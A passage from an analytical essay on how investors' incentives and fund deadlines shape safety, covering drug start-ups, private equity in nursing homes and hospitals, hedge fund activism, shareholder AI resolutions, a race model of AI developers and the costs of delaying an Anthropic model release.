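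Li, Wang and colleagues study drug start-ups directly. Their working paper includes 160 biotechnology companies that went public. A typical one had started more than twelve projects, dropped about a third of them before listing, and taken only one as far as phase 2. (Phase 1 is a small safety trial with 10 to 50 volunteers, phase 2 enrolls 50 to 200 people, and phase 3 enrolls 200 to 3,000.) The paper uses these companies only to describe the setting, and its main tests use about 90,600 quarterly records of drug projects at US venture-backed companies from 2000 to 2020.

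The tests compare start-ups whose investors held many companies with those whose investors held few. Investors with fewer companies were more likely to join the board, and their start-ups' drugs moved more slowly. In an average quarter, 1.4% of projects reached the next phase. A one-standard-deviation increase in investors' portfolio size raised that chance by 0.45 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant only for projects that had not passed phase 1, and only for diseases in which trials typically take more than about eight years.

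Larger investors may pick better drugs. To account for this, Li, Wang and colleagues used a change unrelated to biology. Sixteen US states told their public pension funds to invest with sustainability in mind, and venture firms that depended on those funds spread their money more widely. Drug projects at start-ups already in the firms' portfolios then advanced faster. Another test used new direct flights between a start-up's city and its lead investor's city, which made visits easier. After these flights began, early projects slowed down and later ones, if anything, sped up.

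This is good evidence that closely involved investors hold back slow, early research. It is weaker evidence about deadlines, because funds with few companies and funds with many both last about ten years. A better test of deadlines would compare the same start-up's projects when its investors' funds had eight years left and when they had two.

One such dispute occurred at Acerta Pharma, which developed the blood cancer drug acalabrutinib. In 2014 the founding chief executive wanted to pursue the most common adult leukaemia, although he expected a trial against ibrutinib, a rival drug already approved for that disease, to take many years. The lead investor, a small blood cancer fund, preferred a rare lymphoma that qualified for faster approval. The investors had already pushed the company away from rheumatoid arthritis, and they eventually replaced the chief executive. The drug was approved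 for the lymphoma in 2017, and early sales were below $100 million. Approval for the leukaemia followed in 2019, and sales reached $2.5 billion in 2023.

The investors therefore changed a decision about research, which few cases in this field show. Their motive is less clear, because the lead investor had also been the first to finance ibrutinib and so had another reason to avoid competition between the two drugs. Leukaemia patients got the company's drug after AstraZeneca bought the company, though perhaps later than they could have.

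### Weak drugs that stay in trials

Investors usually attach conditions, called milestones, to the later stages of their funding. They might promise a start-up $60 million and pay $20 million at signing, $20 million when the first volunteer takes the drug and $20 million when phase 2 begins. If the drug does badly in phase 1, they can withhold the last payment and lose $40 million instead of $60 million.

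A milestone can also reward a company for continuing with a drug it should drop. A safe but ineffective drug can pass phase 1. If the founders then start phase 2, the company receives $20 million, the staff keep their jobs for about two more years, and everyone's shares keep some chance of a large payoff. Founders who admit that the drug looks weak get none of this. The investors may not object, because a company with a drug in phase 2 is usually easier to sell.

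A company can trigger a payment for starting a trial once it has the money and permission to do so, but it can trigger a payment for shrinking tumours in a fifth of its patients only if the drug has some effect. Some investors try to reward early failure. According to Li, Wang and colleagues, the biotechnology investor Atlas Venture helps its start-ups design "killer experimentation", meaning tests that would expose a bad idea before it becomes expensive.

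*VC Funds* (Kandel, Leshchinskii and Yuklea, 2011) models how an approaching deadline makes this worse. In the model, the fund's managers learn privately, halfway through a project, whether it is good and how long it will take. When the fund closes, it must sell any unfinished projects. Ideally, the managers would stop bad projects at once and support good ones for as long as they took.

Suppose an unfinished project is worth $100 million if it is good and nothing if it is bad, and continuing either kind until the fund's term ends costs $20 million. Buyers know that half of the projects are good but can't tell which, so they pay $50 million for each. A manager who keeps a bad project going sells it at a $30 million profit and receives a fifth of that, or $6 million, but would earn nothing from shutting it down.

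A fund with one project of each kind ends up with $60 million after costs. If it could credibly close the bad project, buyers would pay $100 million for the good one and the fund would keep $80 million. The managers may also neglect the good project if it will finish after the fund closes, because it earns them the same $6 million as the bad one.

In the 2005 draft of the article, *Start-up funding inefficiencies due to VC's Limited horizon*, Kandel and colleagues calculate the loss from a model rather than measuring it. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, it is between 10% and 25% of the value the fund could have created. The draft also repeats an industry estimate that about half of the projects that funds shut down after the 2000 crash were potentially good, but nobody can check such a figure.

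Drug companies appear to continue with weak candidates. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) examined 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. Companies that had never successfully developed a drug were more likely than established ones to move a candidate from phase 1 to phase 2. Their candidates then produced much less promising results, and fewer went on to phase 3 or approval.

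Guedj and Scharfstein attribute this behavior to managers who will not give up their only viable drug, against the interests of their shareholders. Milestones and deadlines would seem to encourage the same behavior, but all the companies in the study were already public, and the pattern was stronger at young companies with a lot of cash. If impatient investors were the cause, it should have been strongest at companies that were running out of money.

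The choice of drugs may also explain part of the gap. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, a study of more than 3,000 US drug projects from 1980 to 1994, points out that companies choose which compounds to test partly on commercial grounds, such as how profitable the market looks. A large company may drop an effective drug because it would not sell enough of it, while a small company might reasonably continue.

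The studies also define success differently. Li, Wang and colleagues treat a drug's move into the next phase as progress, and conclude that attentive investors do damage because their companies' drugs advance less often. Guedj and Scharfstein treat some of these moves as mistakes. If young companies advance too many weak drugs, an investor who holds a few back could be helping them. Li, Wang and colleagues partly address this objection. Among abandoned projects, they found that attentive investors were associated with more closures for reasons of priority, but not with more closures of drugs that had failed to work. However, that test covered only 376 projects, and more than two fifths of them had no stated reason for closure.

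### What happens to patients

Testing a weak drug burdens the patients who volunteer for the trial. Healio's *1 in 6 patients in phase 2 cancer trials receive therapies* (2025) describes a study by Kimmelman and colleagues, which found that about one phase 2 cancer patient in six received a treatment that later won approval. The rest accepted extra burdens, and sometimes side effects, for a drug that was never approved. If young companies send more weak drugs into phase 2, more patients will be in that position.

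But the figure covers trials generally, including those of large companies. Some failures are also unavoidable, because nobody can know in advance which drugs work. Neither Guedj and Scharfstein nor Li, Wang and colleagues counted injuries, so their studies don't show that patients come to more harm when a venture fund is close to its deadline.

Regulators stop most weak drugs before they reach the wider public. Li, Wang and colleagues report that less than 18% of drugs that entered clinical trials had won approval by June 2023. An investor who rushes a bad drug into phase 2 will therefore usually lose money on it and be unable to sell it to the public.

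FDA review still misses some dangers. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in one person in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including even one case. The FDA also approves some drugs for serious diseases on earlier evidence, on condition that the company confirms the benefit later. An investor with a deadline has a reason to favor that route, as Acerta's did. The FDA can refuse a drug but can't make a company run a trial that its investors have dropped, so delay is the harm to patients that regulators are least able to prevent.

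Theranos, a blood-testing company, is the clearest recent case of a venture-style company harming patients. *Startup Governance* (Pollman, 2019), a law review article, describes how it raised $900 million and reached a valuation of $9 billion with a testing device that did not work reliably. At the time, US laboratories could offer many of their own tests without the approval a drug needs. Patients had already received results when an employee alerted regulators and the *Wall Street Journal*. But Theranos also deceived its investors, and Pollman uses the case as an example of weak supervision, not of a fund that had to sell.

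### Pressure to sell after ten years

Venture funds can also run past their contractual deadlines. Axios' *Dear venture capitalists* (2024) reported that venture funds had held 37% of private companies worth over $1 billion for at least nine years, and 13% for more than twelve. The funds' backers had to approve repeated extensions, and Axios thought they were getting tired of it.

In Pollman's account, more people come to want a listing the longer a start-up waits. Employees usually earn their share options over four years and lose any they have not used after ten. Using the options can cost a great deal in fees and tax, and the shares may be impossible to sell, so by the tenth year staff may want a listing as badly as the first investors do. Late investors sometimes obtain terms on the price or timing of a listing that guarantee them a return, possibly at the expense of everyone else.

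Directors need the company's valuation to keep rising, because a fall would heavily dilute existing shareholders in the next funding round and make employees' options worthless. Pollman argues that boards will therefore put growth ahead of compliance unless poor compliance threatens the sale. She cites research in which companies that later went public took an average of six years to become serious about governance. A coming sale can improve safety as well as weaken it, because a buyer who inspects the company's records carefully can give the board a reason to put them in order.

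Companies can let some shareholders sell early. The data company Palantir offered to buy back $225 million of shares from staff, and the venture firm Benchmark was able to sell part of its Uber stake when it settled its lawsuit against one of the company's founders. But Pollman's examples are mostly software companies. A drug start-up can often list while its best drug is still in phase 1 or 2, so stock-market investors take on the rest of the wait.

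### Longer-lived funds

If ten years is too short to develop a drug, the simplest remedy is a longer fund. Much of the case for longer-term investment comes from Josh Lerner, an economist at Harvard Business School. Barrot quotes his observation that venture funds favor industries with "fast innovation clock speeds", such as software. Lerner and Ramana Nanda later warned that the venture model suits only a narrow range of technologies. Barrot, drawing on work by Gompers and Lerner, traces the ten-year limit to a 1958 partnership that copied the terms of property and oil ventures, so it was not chosen with drugs in mind.

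The investors who back venture funds could usually wait longer for a return. Kandel and colleagues note that most are large institutions with varied investments and long horizons. A pension fund that expects to pay pensions in 2060, for example, can in principle hold a stake in a drug company for fifteen years.

The best test of the remedy comes from China. In *The Impact of Patient Capital*, Li, Liu and Xu (2026) study a 2014 reform that let insurance companies invest in venture funds that raise money in yuan. The reform did not apply to dollar funds. Many Chinese venture firms run both kinds, so Li, Liu and Xu could compare two funds under the same managers. They also confirmed that insurers were patient, in that they were less likely than companies, local governments or wealthy individuals to sell their share of a fund early.

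After the reform, the yuan funds bought into companies that were 1.2 years younger on average and held them about nine months longer than the dollar funds did. The rate at which their companies listed or found a buyer rose by 55%, and the companies' patents rose by 69%. In a separate survey, 116 fund managers chose terms for hypothetical funds with different backers. They set longer lives for funds with more insurance money.

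These results support Lerner, but Li, Liu and Xu call their paper preliminary, and the effects are large for a reform that raised insurers' share of the money by only about three percentage points. They could not observe what the funds earned. The companies they studied came from many industries, and a patent does not show that a drug works or that a laboratory is safe.

A longer fund life has drawbacks for the backers. The deadline forces managers to sell their holdings, return the money and show what they have achieved before they ask for more. Without it, Kandel and colleagues argue, managers could hide bad projects and keep their backers' money indefinitely. Guedj and Scharfstein's finding about cash-rich companies suggests a similar problem, that a start-up whose investors face no deadline may find it easier to keep a hopeless drug in trials.

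Fund managers can already give a single company more time by setting up a new fund, called a continuation vehicle, to buy it from the old one. Ivashina, Mayer and Phalippou (2026) model these sales in *Private Equity Continuation Vehicles* and find that the extra time can help promising companies. But the managers act for both the seller and the buyer, and they know more about the company than the backers of either fund, which lets them take some of the gain for themselves.

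Kandel and colleagues suggest narrower changes. A fund could cut its managers' share of the proceeds from unfinished projects, so they gain less from continuing bad ones. It could let them keep a claim on a good project's profits after the fund closes. Or it could invest alongside a much younger fund that knows as much about the project and doesn't need to sell. Some funds write off everything unfinished at the end, which removes the reward for hiding failures but also ends work on good drugs that are running late.

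A longer-lived fund is probably worth trying for slow research, especially if managers who do badly can still be replaced. Its managers would still prefer a quick sale if backers ranked them only by yearly return, so backers would also have to consider total profit.

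## What hedge funds, private equity and stock markets change

When a venture fund sells its stake, its influence passes to the buyer. The buyer may be a private equity firm that wants control of the company, a hedge fund that wants a few percent of it, or thousands of stock-market shareholders who will never meet its managers. These investors make money in different ways and can demand different things.

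### Private equity's borrowed money

A private equity firm usually buys a company with a large loan that the company itself must repay. Suppose a firm buys a contract drug manufacturer for $100 million. The table shows the firm's return at three later sale prices, before interest.

| Sale price | Firm paid the whole $100 million | Firm paid $25 million and borrowed $75 million |
|---|---|---|
| $150 million | 50% | 200% |
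| $100 million | 0% | 0% |
| $75 million | −25% | −100% |

The loan also cuts what the owner can lose in an accident from $100 million to $25 million. A safeguard that lowers the chance of a $100 million accident by one percentage point is worth $1 million to an owner without debt, but only $250,000 to one who borrowed three quarters of the price. The lender could insist on the safeguard, but has less reason to do so if it has first claim on the buildings.

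A private equity firm controls the board of a company it buys, so it can replace managers and cut budgets without persuading other shareholders. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) explains that these firms typically sell a company within three to seven years and that a deal rarely succeeds if the business carries on as before. In 2007 the Carlyle Group paid about $6.3 billion for the nursing home chain HCR ManorCare, three quarters of it with debt. Four years later it sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion, and the homes had to start paying rent. A *Washington Post* investigation found that care got worse after the sale. The chain entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2018.

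### What happened to patients

The most detailed evidence on safety after a private equity purchase comes from US nursing homes and hospitals. It shows that a change of owner can affect the safety of care, but not that private equity makes a laboratory or an AI developer more dangerous.

Gupta and colleagues studied 4.2 million short-stay patients in for-profit nursing homes, all on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. Private equity firms had bought 1,674 of the homes. The researchers compared each of these homes before and after the purchase, and with other for-profit homes over the same years. After a purchase, patients' chance of dying during the stay or in the following 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%.

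But the homes also began admitting healthier patients after the purchase, which would hide some of the damage. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that patients tend to choose a nearby home, so people who live close to one owned by private equity are more likely to go there, whatever their health. With this method, they found an 11% increase in deaths. About one patient in six died within the period, so the increase means roughly 18 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, estimated a 10% increase, or 20,150 extra deaths over twelve years.

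After the purchases, nursing assistants spent 3% fewer hours per patient, and the homes' interest payments more than tripled. The homes also hired more registered nurses, who handle medical care, and the sickest patients seem to have fared no worse. Deaths rose mainly among patients at lower risk, who depend more on assistants to help them move and stay clean.

Other researchers have found less harm. Gupta and colleagues cite a study of five nursing home chains in Ohio. It used a similar distance method and found little decline in quality, but it did not measure deaths. Another study found that private equity increased nurse availability where homes had many competitors and reduced it where they had few. During the COVID-19 pandemic, homes owned by private equity did as well as others or better.

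Findings on hospitals also conflict. *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 hospitals that private equity firms bought with 259 similar hospitals that they did not buy, using Medicare data from up to three years before and after each purchase. Infections, falls and other harms to patients rose by 25.4% at the purchased hospitals relative to the comparison group, or 4.6 more cases per 10,000 stays. Bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes placed in large veins) rose by 37.7%, even though the purchased hospitals placed 16.2% fewer lines.

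Deaths in these hospitals fell slightly, but the difference had disappeared 30 days after discharge. The hospitals were treating somewhat younger patients and transferring more of them elsewhere, which may explain the fall. Kannan and colleagues caution that private equity firms do not choose hospitals at random, so the study cannot prove that the purchases caused the harm.

Miller's *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*, written for Harvard Medical School, describes a follow-up study that found seven more deaths per 10,000 emergency visits, an increase of 13%. Salary spending in the emergency departments had fallen by 18%.

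Gao, Sevilir and Kim (2023), in *Private Equity in the Hospital Industry*, reach a more favorable conclusion. They tracked hospitals for up to eight years after private equity firms bought them and found no increase in deaths or readmissions among patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia. By the end of that period, the number of nurses, pharmacists and physicians had recovered, but the number of administrative staff was still 20% below its earlier level. Patient satisfaction fell, but it fell just as much after other for-profit companies bought hospitals.

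Both findings could be right. Gao and colleagues found that medical staff numbers fell for the first four years before recovering, and Kannan and colleagues counted injuries only for the first three years. Many falls and infections are also not fatal. The emergency deaths are harder to reconcile with Gao's results, but those deaths cover a wider range of conditions.

The effect also varies with the kind of care. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* reports that heart attack patients were less likely to die after a private equity firm bought the hospital, with no clear change for four other conditions. In primary care, Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026), in *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, found no meaningful change in hospital admissions.

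Gupta and colleagues suggest that private equity does the most damage where customers cannot judge quality and the government pays most of the bill. They cite research that found safer workplaces and better products after buyouts in other industries. If they are right, a private equity firm that buys a contract drug manufacturer might protect the purity of its drugs, because customers can test it, but neglect the containment of a dangerous organism, because customers have no way to check it.

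### Activist hedge funds and research

An activist hedge fund buys a small stake in a listed company and campaigns for changes that will raise the share price. It might demand that the company sell a division, pay out cash or cut research. The fund does not control the board, so it has to persuade other shareholders to back it or threaten the board with a vote to elect new directors. *How does hedge fund activism reshape corporate innovation?* (Brav, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) cites research showing that share prices rise by 5% to 7% on average when the market learns of a campaign. A fund with a $600 million stake would gain about $36 million from a 6% rise.

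Laurence Fink, the head of BlackRock, the world's largest institutional investor, warned in 2015 that activist investors encouraged quick gains at the expense of long-term value. This pressure could affect research budgets. For example, the activist fund Trian Partners criticized research spending at the chemical company DuPont and proposed splitting the company up.

Brav and colleagues examined research at target companies in the five years after a campaign began. The companies spent less on research but produced more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often. They concentrated on their main technologies and sold patents they had less use for. Inventors who stayed became more productive than inventors at similar companies, and those who left did better at their new employers.

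Brav and colleagues ran three further tests to check whether activists pick companies that are about to improve anyway. Companies whose managers openly fought the campaign showed similar changes, which suggests the managers had not been planning them. Companies also improved more when a fund that already held their shares turned activist than when it stayed passive. Finally, for patents filed before the campaign, approval raised the share price by 0.31 to 0.45 percentage points more if it came just after the campaign began than if it came just before.

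This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that activists ruin research. But the activists chose mature companies, not young ones that needed help to grow. Patents also don't measure most safety work. A company that halved its testing for accidental releases would look more efficient by these measures, because it would spend less and probably file as many patents.

At young drug companies, by contrast, hedge funds often supply the money. Some funds buy a stake in the last private funding round, buy more shares when the company goes public, and later buy new shares directly from the company, often soon after a good trial result. This money can keep a drug in development after a venture fund has to sell its stake. The arrangement also pressures the company to produce an encouraging result before its cash runs out.

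When a drug fails, hedge funds may want the company to close. Suppose the company has $100 million in cash but its shares are worth only $70 million in total. A fund buys a tenth of the shares for $7 million and campaigns for the company to shut down. If shareholders receive $90 million after closing costs, the fund gets $9 million. Guedj and Scharfstein found that young companies with plenty of cash kept weak drugs in trials. Such campaigns might correct that problem, but they could also end work on a good drug that needs more time.

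### Betting on bad news

Hedge funds can also profit when a company's shares fall. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. If it sells 100,000 shares at $50 and buys them back at $20, it makes $3 million before costs. The chance of profit gives short sellers a reason to look for dangers that the company's owners would prefer not to hear about.

In August 2016 the short seller Muddy Waters claimed that hackers could attack pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical. Muddy Waters had worked with MedSec, a security company that had found the flaws and stood to share in the profits. St. Jude denied the claims and sued. In January 2017 the FDA confirmed weaknesses in the transmitter that patients kept at home, and that August it approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States.

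Short sellers also helped to expose problems at Cassava Sciences, which was developing a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In 2021 two scientists who had bet against its shares petitioned the FDA through a lawyer to stop its trials, alleging data manipulation in the underlying research. The trials continued. In 2024 Cassava agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $40 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, that it had misled investors about an earlier trial. The drug failed in phase 3 later that year.

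These cases count in hedge funds' favor, but short sellers also have a reason to exaggerate, and they choose when to publish. Muddy Waters made its claims before St. Jude had a fix, which could have helped an attacker. Short sellers also can't easily bet against a private company. Theranos never listed, so a skeptical fund had no simple way to profit from showing that its blood tests did not work.

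Short sellers also have little interest in harm that the company won't pay for. If a company's laboratory could start a pandemic that nobody could trace back to it, news of the danger might barely move the share price. A short seller would have a reason to investigate only if it expected regulators or customers to react.

### Research after a listing

Stock-market shareholders make money from dividends and rising share prices. They can elect directors, sue over misleading statements or sell their shares. As with venture funds, the option to sell doesn't necessarily make them impatient if buyers can judge the company's research. Critics worry that stock-market buyers can't do this and instead judge the company by its quarterly earnings.

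*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compares US companies that completed a listing with others that applied to list but withdrew. Simply comparing listed and private companies would not settle whether listing affects innovation, because companies may list just after their best discoveries. The companies that withdrew might have been weaker, so Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq stock index shortly after each company applied. Companies were more likely to withdraw if the index fell in those weeks, and the fall had little to do with the quality of their research. Index movements at other times had no effect on later research, which supports the method.

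The study covered applications from 1985 to 2003, according to Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2013). Companies produced as many patents after listing as before, but later patents cited the new ones about 40% less often. Companies that stayed private showed no such decline.

The fall in citations may have causes other than impatient shareholders. Skilled inventors left after the listings and those who stayed became less productive, perhaps because they could now sell their shares. The listed companies also hired new inventors and bought technology from outside, so they may have replaced some of their own research instead of giving it up.

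Later work is divided. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015) found that listed US companies invested less than similar private ones, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. Acharya and Xu (2017) found that in industries that depend on outside money, listed companies produced more and better patents than private ones. *Going Public* (2015) predicts that companies innovate more after listing but take fewer risks in doing so.

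Acharya and Xu's result seems most relevant to a drug start-up that cannot pay for its next trial. Listing on a stock market may make its shareholders less patient but still let it finish more research. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 is too recent to show whether the same is true of AI developers.

### Shareholder resolutions on AI

Shareholders who want more caution can use the SEC's Rule 14a-8, which lets those who own enough shares require a US company to put their proposal to a vote at its annual meeting, according to Ballotpedia. The votes are usually advisory, so the board doesn't have to act on a proposal even if a majority supports it.

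In principle, resolutions suit a shareholder who owns shares across the whole market. The index fund in the earlier example stood to gain $27.5 million from a safeguard, but its manager would earn too little from that gain to pay for an analyst. If another shareholder does the research and drafts the proposal, the manager only has to vote for it.

Shareholder proposals on AI have won sizable minorities of votes. More than 36% of votes at Apple's 2024 meeting supported a report on the company's use of AI, according to *Apple Shareholders Stunted* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026). A proposal on how Apple obtains and uses data for AI was the best supported in 2025. Apple's 2026 ballot had no AI proposal. One on the energy demands of AI and data centres was withdrawn after Apple objected that it amounted to micromanagement.

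In June 2026, 86.14% of votes at the Canadian software company Shopify went against a responsible AI proposal that the board had called a "solution in search of a problem". Some Shopify shares carry extra votes. McLauchlan (2026), in *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*, reports the sponsor's estimate that about 26.7% of independent shareholders supported the proposal. Shareholders of the Canadian bank BMO also rejected a proposal on AI oversight.

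These proposals mostly ask for reports, policies or board supervision. Mondaq's *2026 Proxy Season Summary* lists capital spending, training data and the effects of data centres as the main AI concerns at big technology companies. The votes are therefore little evidence of whether shareholders would accept delaying a profitable model to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

US shareholders are also putting forward fewer proposals of every kind. EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season* counts about 789, down from 951 in 2025, and reports that about 7% of those that reached a vote won a majority, down from 14%. Yet *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that average support rose to 27.9%, its highest level in recent years. This may be because shareholders have become more sympathetic, or because the weakest proposals no longer reach the ballot.

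SEC staff used to tell companies whether they thought a shareholder proposal could lawfully be left off the ballot, but they largely stopped in November 2025. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argues that the change did not cause chaos, because companies excluded proposals at about the usual rate and faced only six lawsuits over the exclusions. His remarks are reported in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. But a small shareholder may be unable to afford a lawsuit, so the low number of lawsuits doesn't show that the exclusions were fair.

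According to ESG Dive, the SEC also plans to propose abolishing Rule 14a-8, which would leave disputes over shareholder proposals to the states. Critics of the rule say that many proposals serve special interests and have little to do with the company's value. As You Sow, a group that represents shareholders, credits the rule with reforms such as independent board leadership. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026) shows that campaigners were still preparing to lobby Congress to save the rule on 1 December 2026.

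### Conditions from a fund's backers

Shareholder resolutions are little use at a private company, but a fund's limited partners could set safety conditions before they commit their money. They often negotiate separate agreements with the fund, called side letters, which may excuse them from investments in areas such as tobacco or weapons. A pension fund could use a side letter to require the managers not to invest in DNA makers that don't screen their orders. It could also ask a private equity fund to keep a minimum number of nursing staff in any nursing home it buys.

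Timing matters because limited partners have little power once they have signed, and they can lose their limited liability if they start running the fund. Fund managers also have the most influence over a start-up before they invest. Once later funding rounds have halved their stake, they may be unable to impose a new safeguard.

Backers can change what managers do, though not always as intended. Li, Wang and colleagues studied US states that asked their pension funds to make sustainable investments, and found that this sped up drug projects. A condition meant to improve safety could also have side effects.

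A single backer would have little influence over a popular fund. If a pension fund offers to supply $10 million of a $100 million fund on condition that every DNA maker in the fund's portfolio screens its orders, the managers can replace it with an investor who sets no conditions. They would find it much harder to replace backers supplying $60 million who all insist on the same condition. The side letters that record such conditions are usually private, so it is hard to know how many backers have tried to set them.

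Conditions work best when an outsider can check them. A pension fund can ask for staffing records or proof that a company screens its orders, but it would struggle to tell whether an AI developer had tested a model thoroughly enough. It could require an independent audit, but it would already have invested its money by the time the results arrived. The side letter would therefore have to set a penalty in advance, such as a smaller share of the profit for the managers.

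## What sets the release date of an AI model

After training an AI model, the developer has to test what it can do, such as whether it would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Good tests can take months, and the developer earns nothing from the model in the meantime.

Three pressures can bring the release date forward. A rival may be about to launch something similar. The company may owe money for chips and data centres whether or not it has a new model to sell. Or its managers may want good news before they next ask investors for money.

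Suppose a developer moves a launch from September to July and cuts its tests from ten weeks to two. The cause could be a rival's launch, the company's bills, or its next funding round. Each was a cause if the developer would have kept to September without that pressure, meaning if the rival had been running late, if the company had had another $50 billion in the bank, or if the round had already closed. Nobody can rerun the decision, but an outsider can often learn when the rival launched, how much cash the company held, and when it next sold shares.

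### A race between two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

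A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is small, the teams are close in ability, so skipping precautions can decide the race.

If two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 don't know either team's capability, and both start at a safety level of s = 0.8, the winner has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If one team cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%, a gain of 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008. The cut also makes its AI slightly more dangerous in the half of cases it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. The team gains on balance, so it makes the cut, and the other team has the same reason to cut its own safety.

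They stop at s = 0.5, where the gain equals the cost. Neither team can then do better by changing only its own safety level, a situation called a Nash equilibrium, but the chance of disaster has reached 50%. In general, when no team knows any team's capabilities, s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
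|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Stronger rivalry always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does too. The effect of information is less obvious. A team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks to catch up. If every team's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the strength of the rivalry. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, and one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1.

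Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more to winning than skimping on safety does. With μ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%, because with more teams, the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking desperate risks.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce the danger by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging. Rival companies might need permission from competition authorities for some of these steps.

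### Where real companies differ from the model

The race in the model ends with the first AI, but companies release AI models repeatedly. No leading developer has stayed ahead for long, and freely downloadable models trail the best paid ones by only about four months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A company that falls behind in July may lead in October, so it loses less by waiting than it would in the model. It is also tempted several times a year to shorten its tests.

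In the model, taking more precautions always makes a team less likely to win, but some customers may prefer a safer product. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic told investors it expects the market to reward reliable and secure AI. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but the third company to build a dangerous AI system can release it too.

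The assumption that every team treats a disaster as the worst possible outcome probably also makes the model too optimistic. A real company's owners can lose only what the company is worth. If they would have lost most of that to a rival anyway, a disaster that kills strangers may cost them little more.

The model doesn't include investors, but e can represent how much an owner minds losing. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and was among six companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside its listing, according to The Tech Portal. An investor with equal stakes in both developers would have an e close to zero and little reason to want either to rush. But such an investor may have no voting rights, as with Amazon's stake in Anthropic.

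AI developers respond to each other when they time releases. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI and Anthropic planned to release new models at the same hour in February 2026, and that Anthropic then moved its launch 15 minutes earlier. The change is clear evidence of rivalry, but it was too small to affect safety testing.

In the registration statement for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, as Yeni Şafak reports. It also conceded that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in the commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. A team in the model would reason the same way. But companies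 list every risk they can think of in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings don't show that Anthropic has ever cut a test short.

### What a six-month delay would cost

Anthropic's updated filing of 2 November 2026 lets us check whether its bills forced it to hurry. The figures below come from Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), The Tech Portal, and The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

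| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| All purchase and lease commitments | 895.4 |
| Part falling before the end of 2030 | 447.5 |
| Part due within twelve months of 30 September 2026 | 69.8 |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | 17.0 |
| Operating expenses, July to September 2026 | 17.5 |
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September 2026 | 131.8 |

Almost all of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is for computing and infrastructure. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity it doesn't use, so postponing a model would not postpone those payments. But about $213.8 billion of the total is in agreements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of likely spending because those contracts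 have no fixed price.

The main cost to Anthropic of delaying a model would be lost sales. Models released in the previous six months earned over 80% of its revenue in the third quarter, according to the filing quoted in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). A six-month delay would lose less than that share, because many customers who moved to the new models would otherwise have kept paying for the old ones.

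Suppose instead that without new models Anthropic's revenue stops growing for six months. It would take in about $34 billion in that time. If revenue had kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would have taken in about $62 billion, so the delay would cost about $28 billion. At 20% growth a quarter, the delay would cost about $11 billion.

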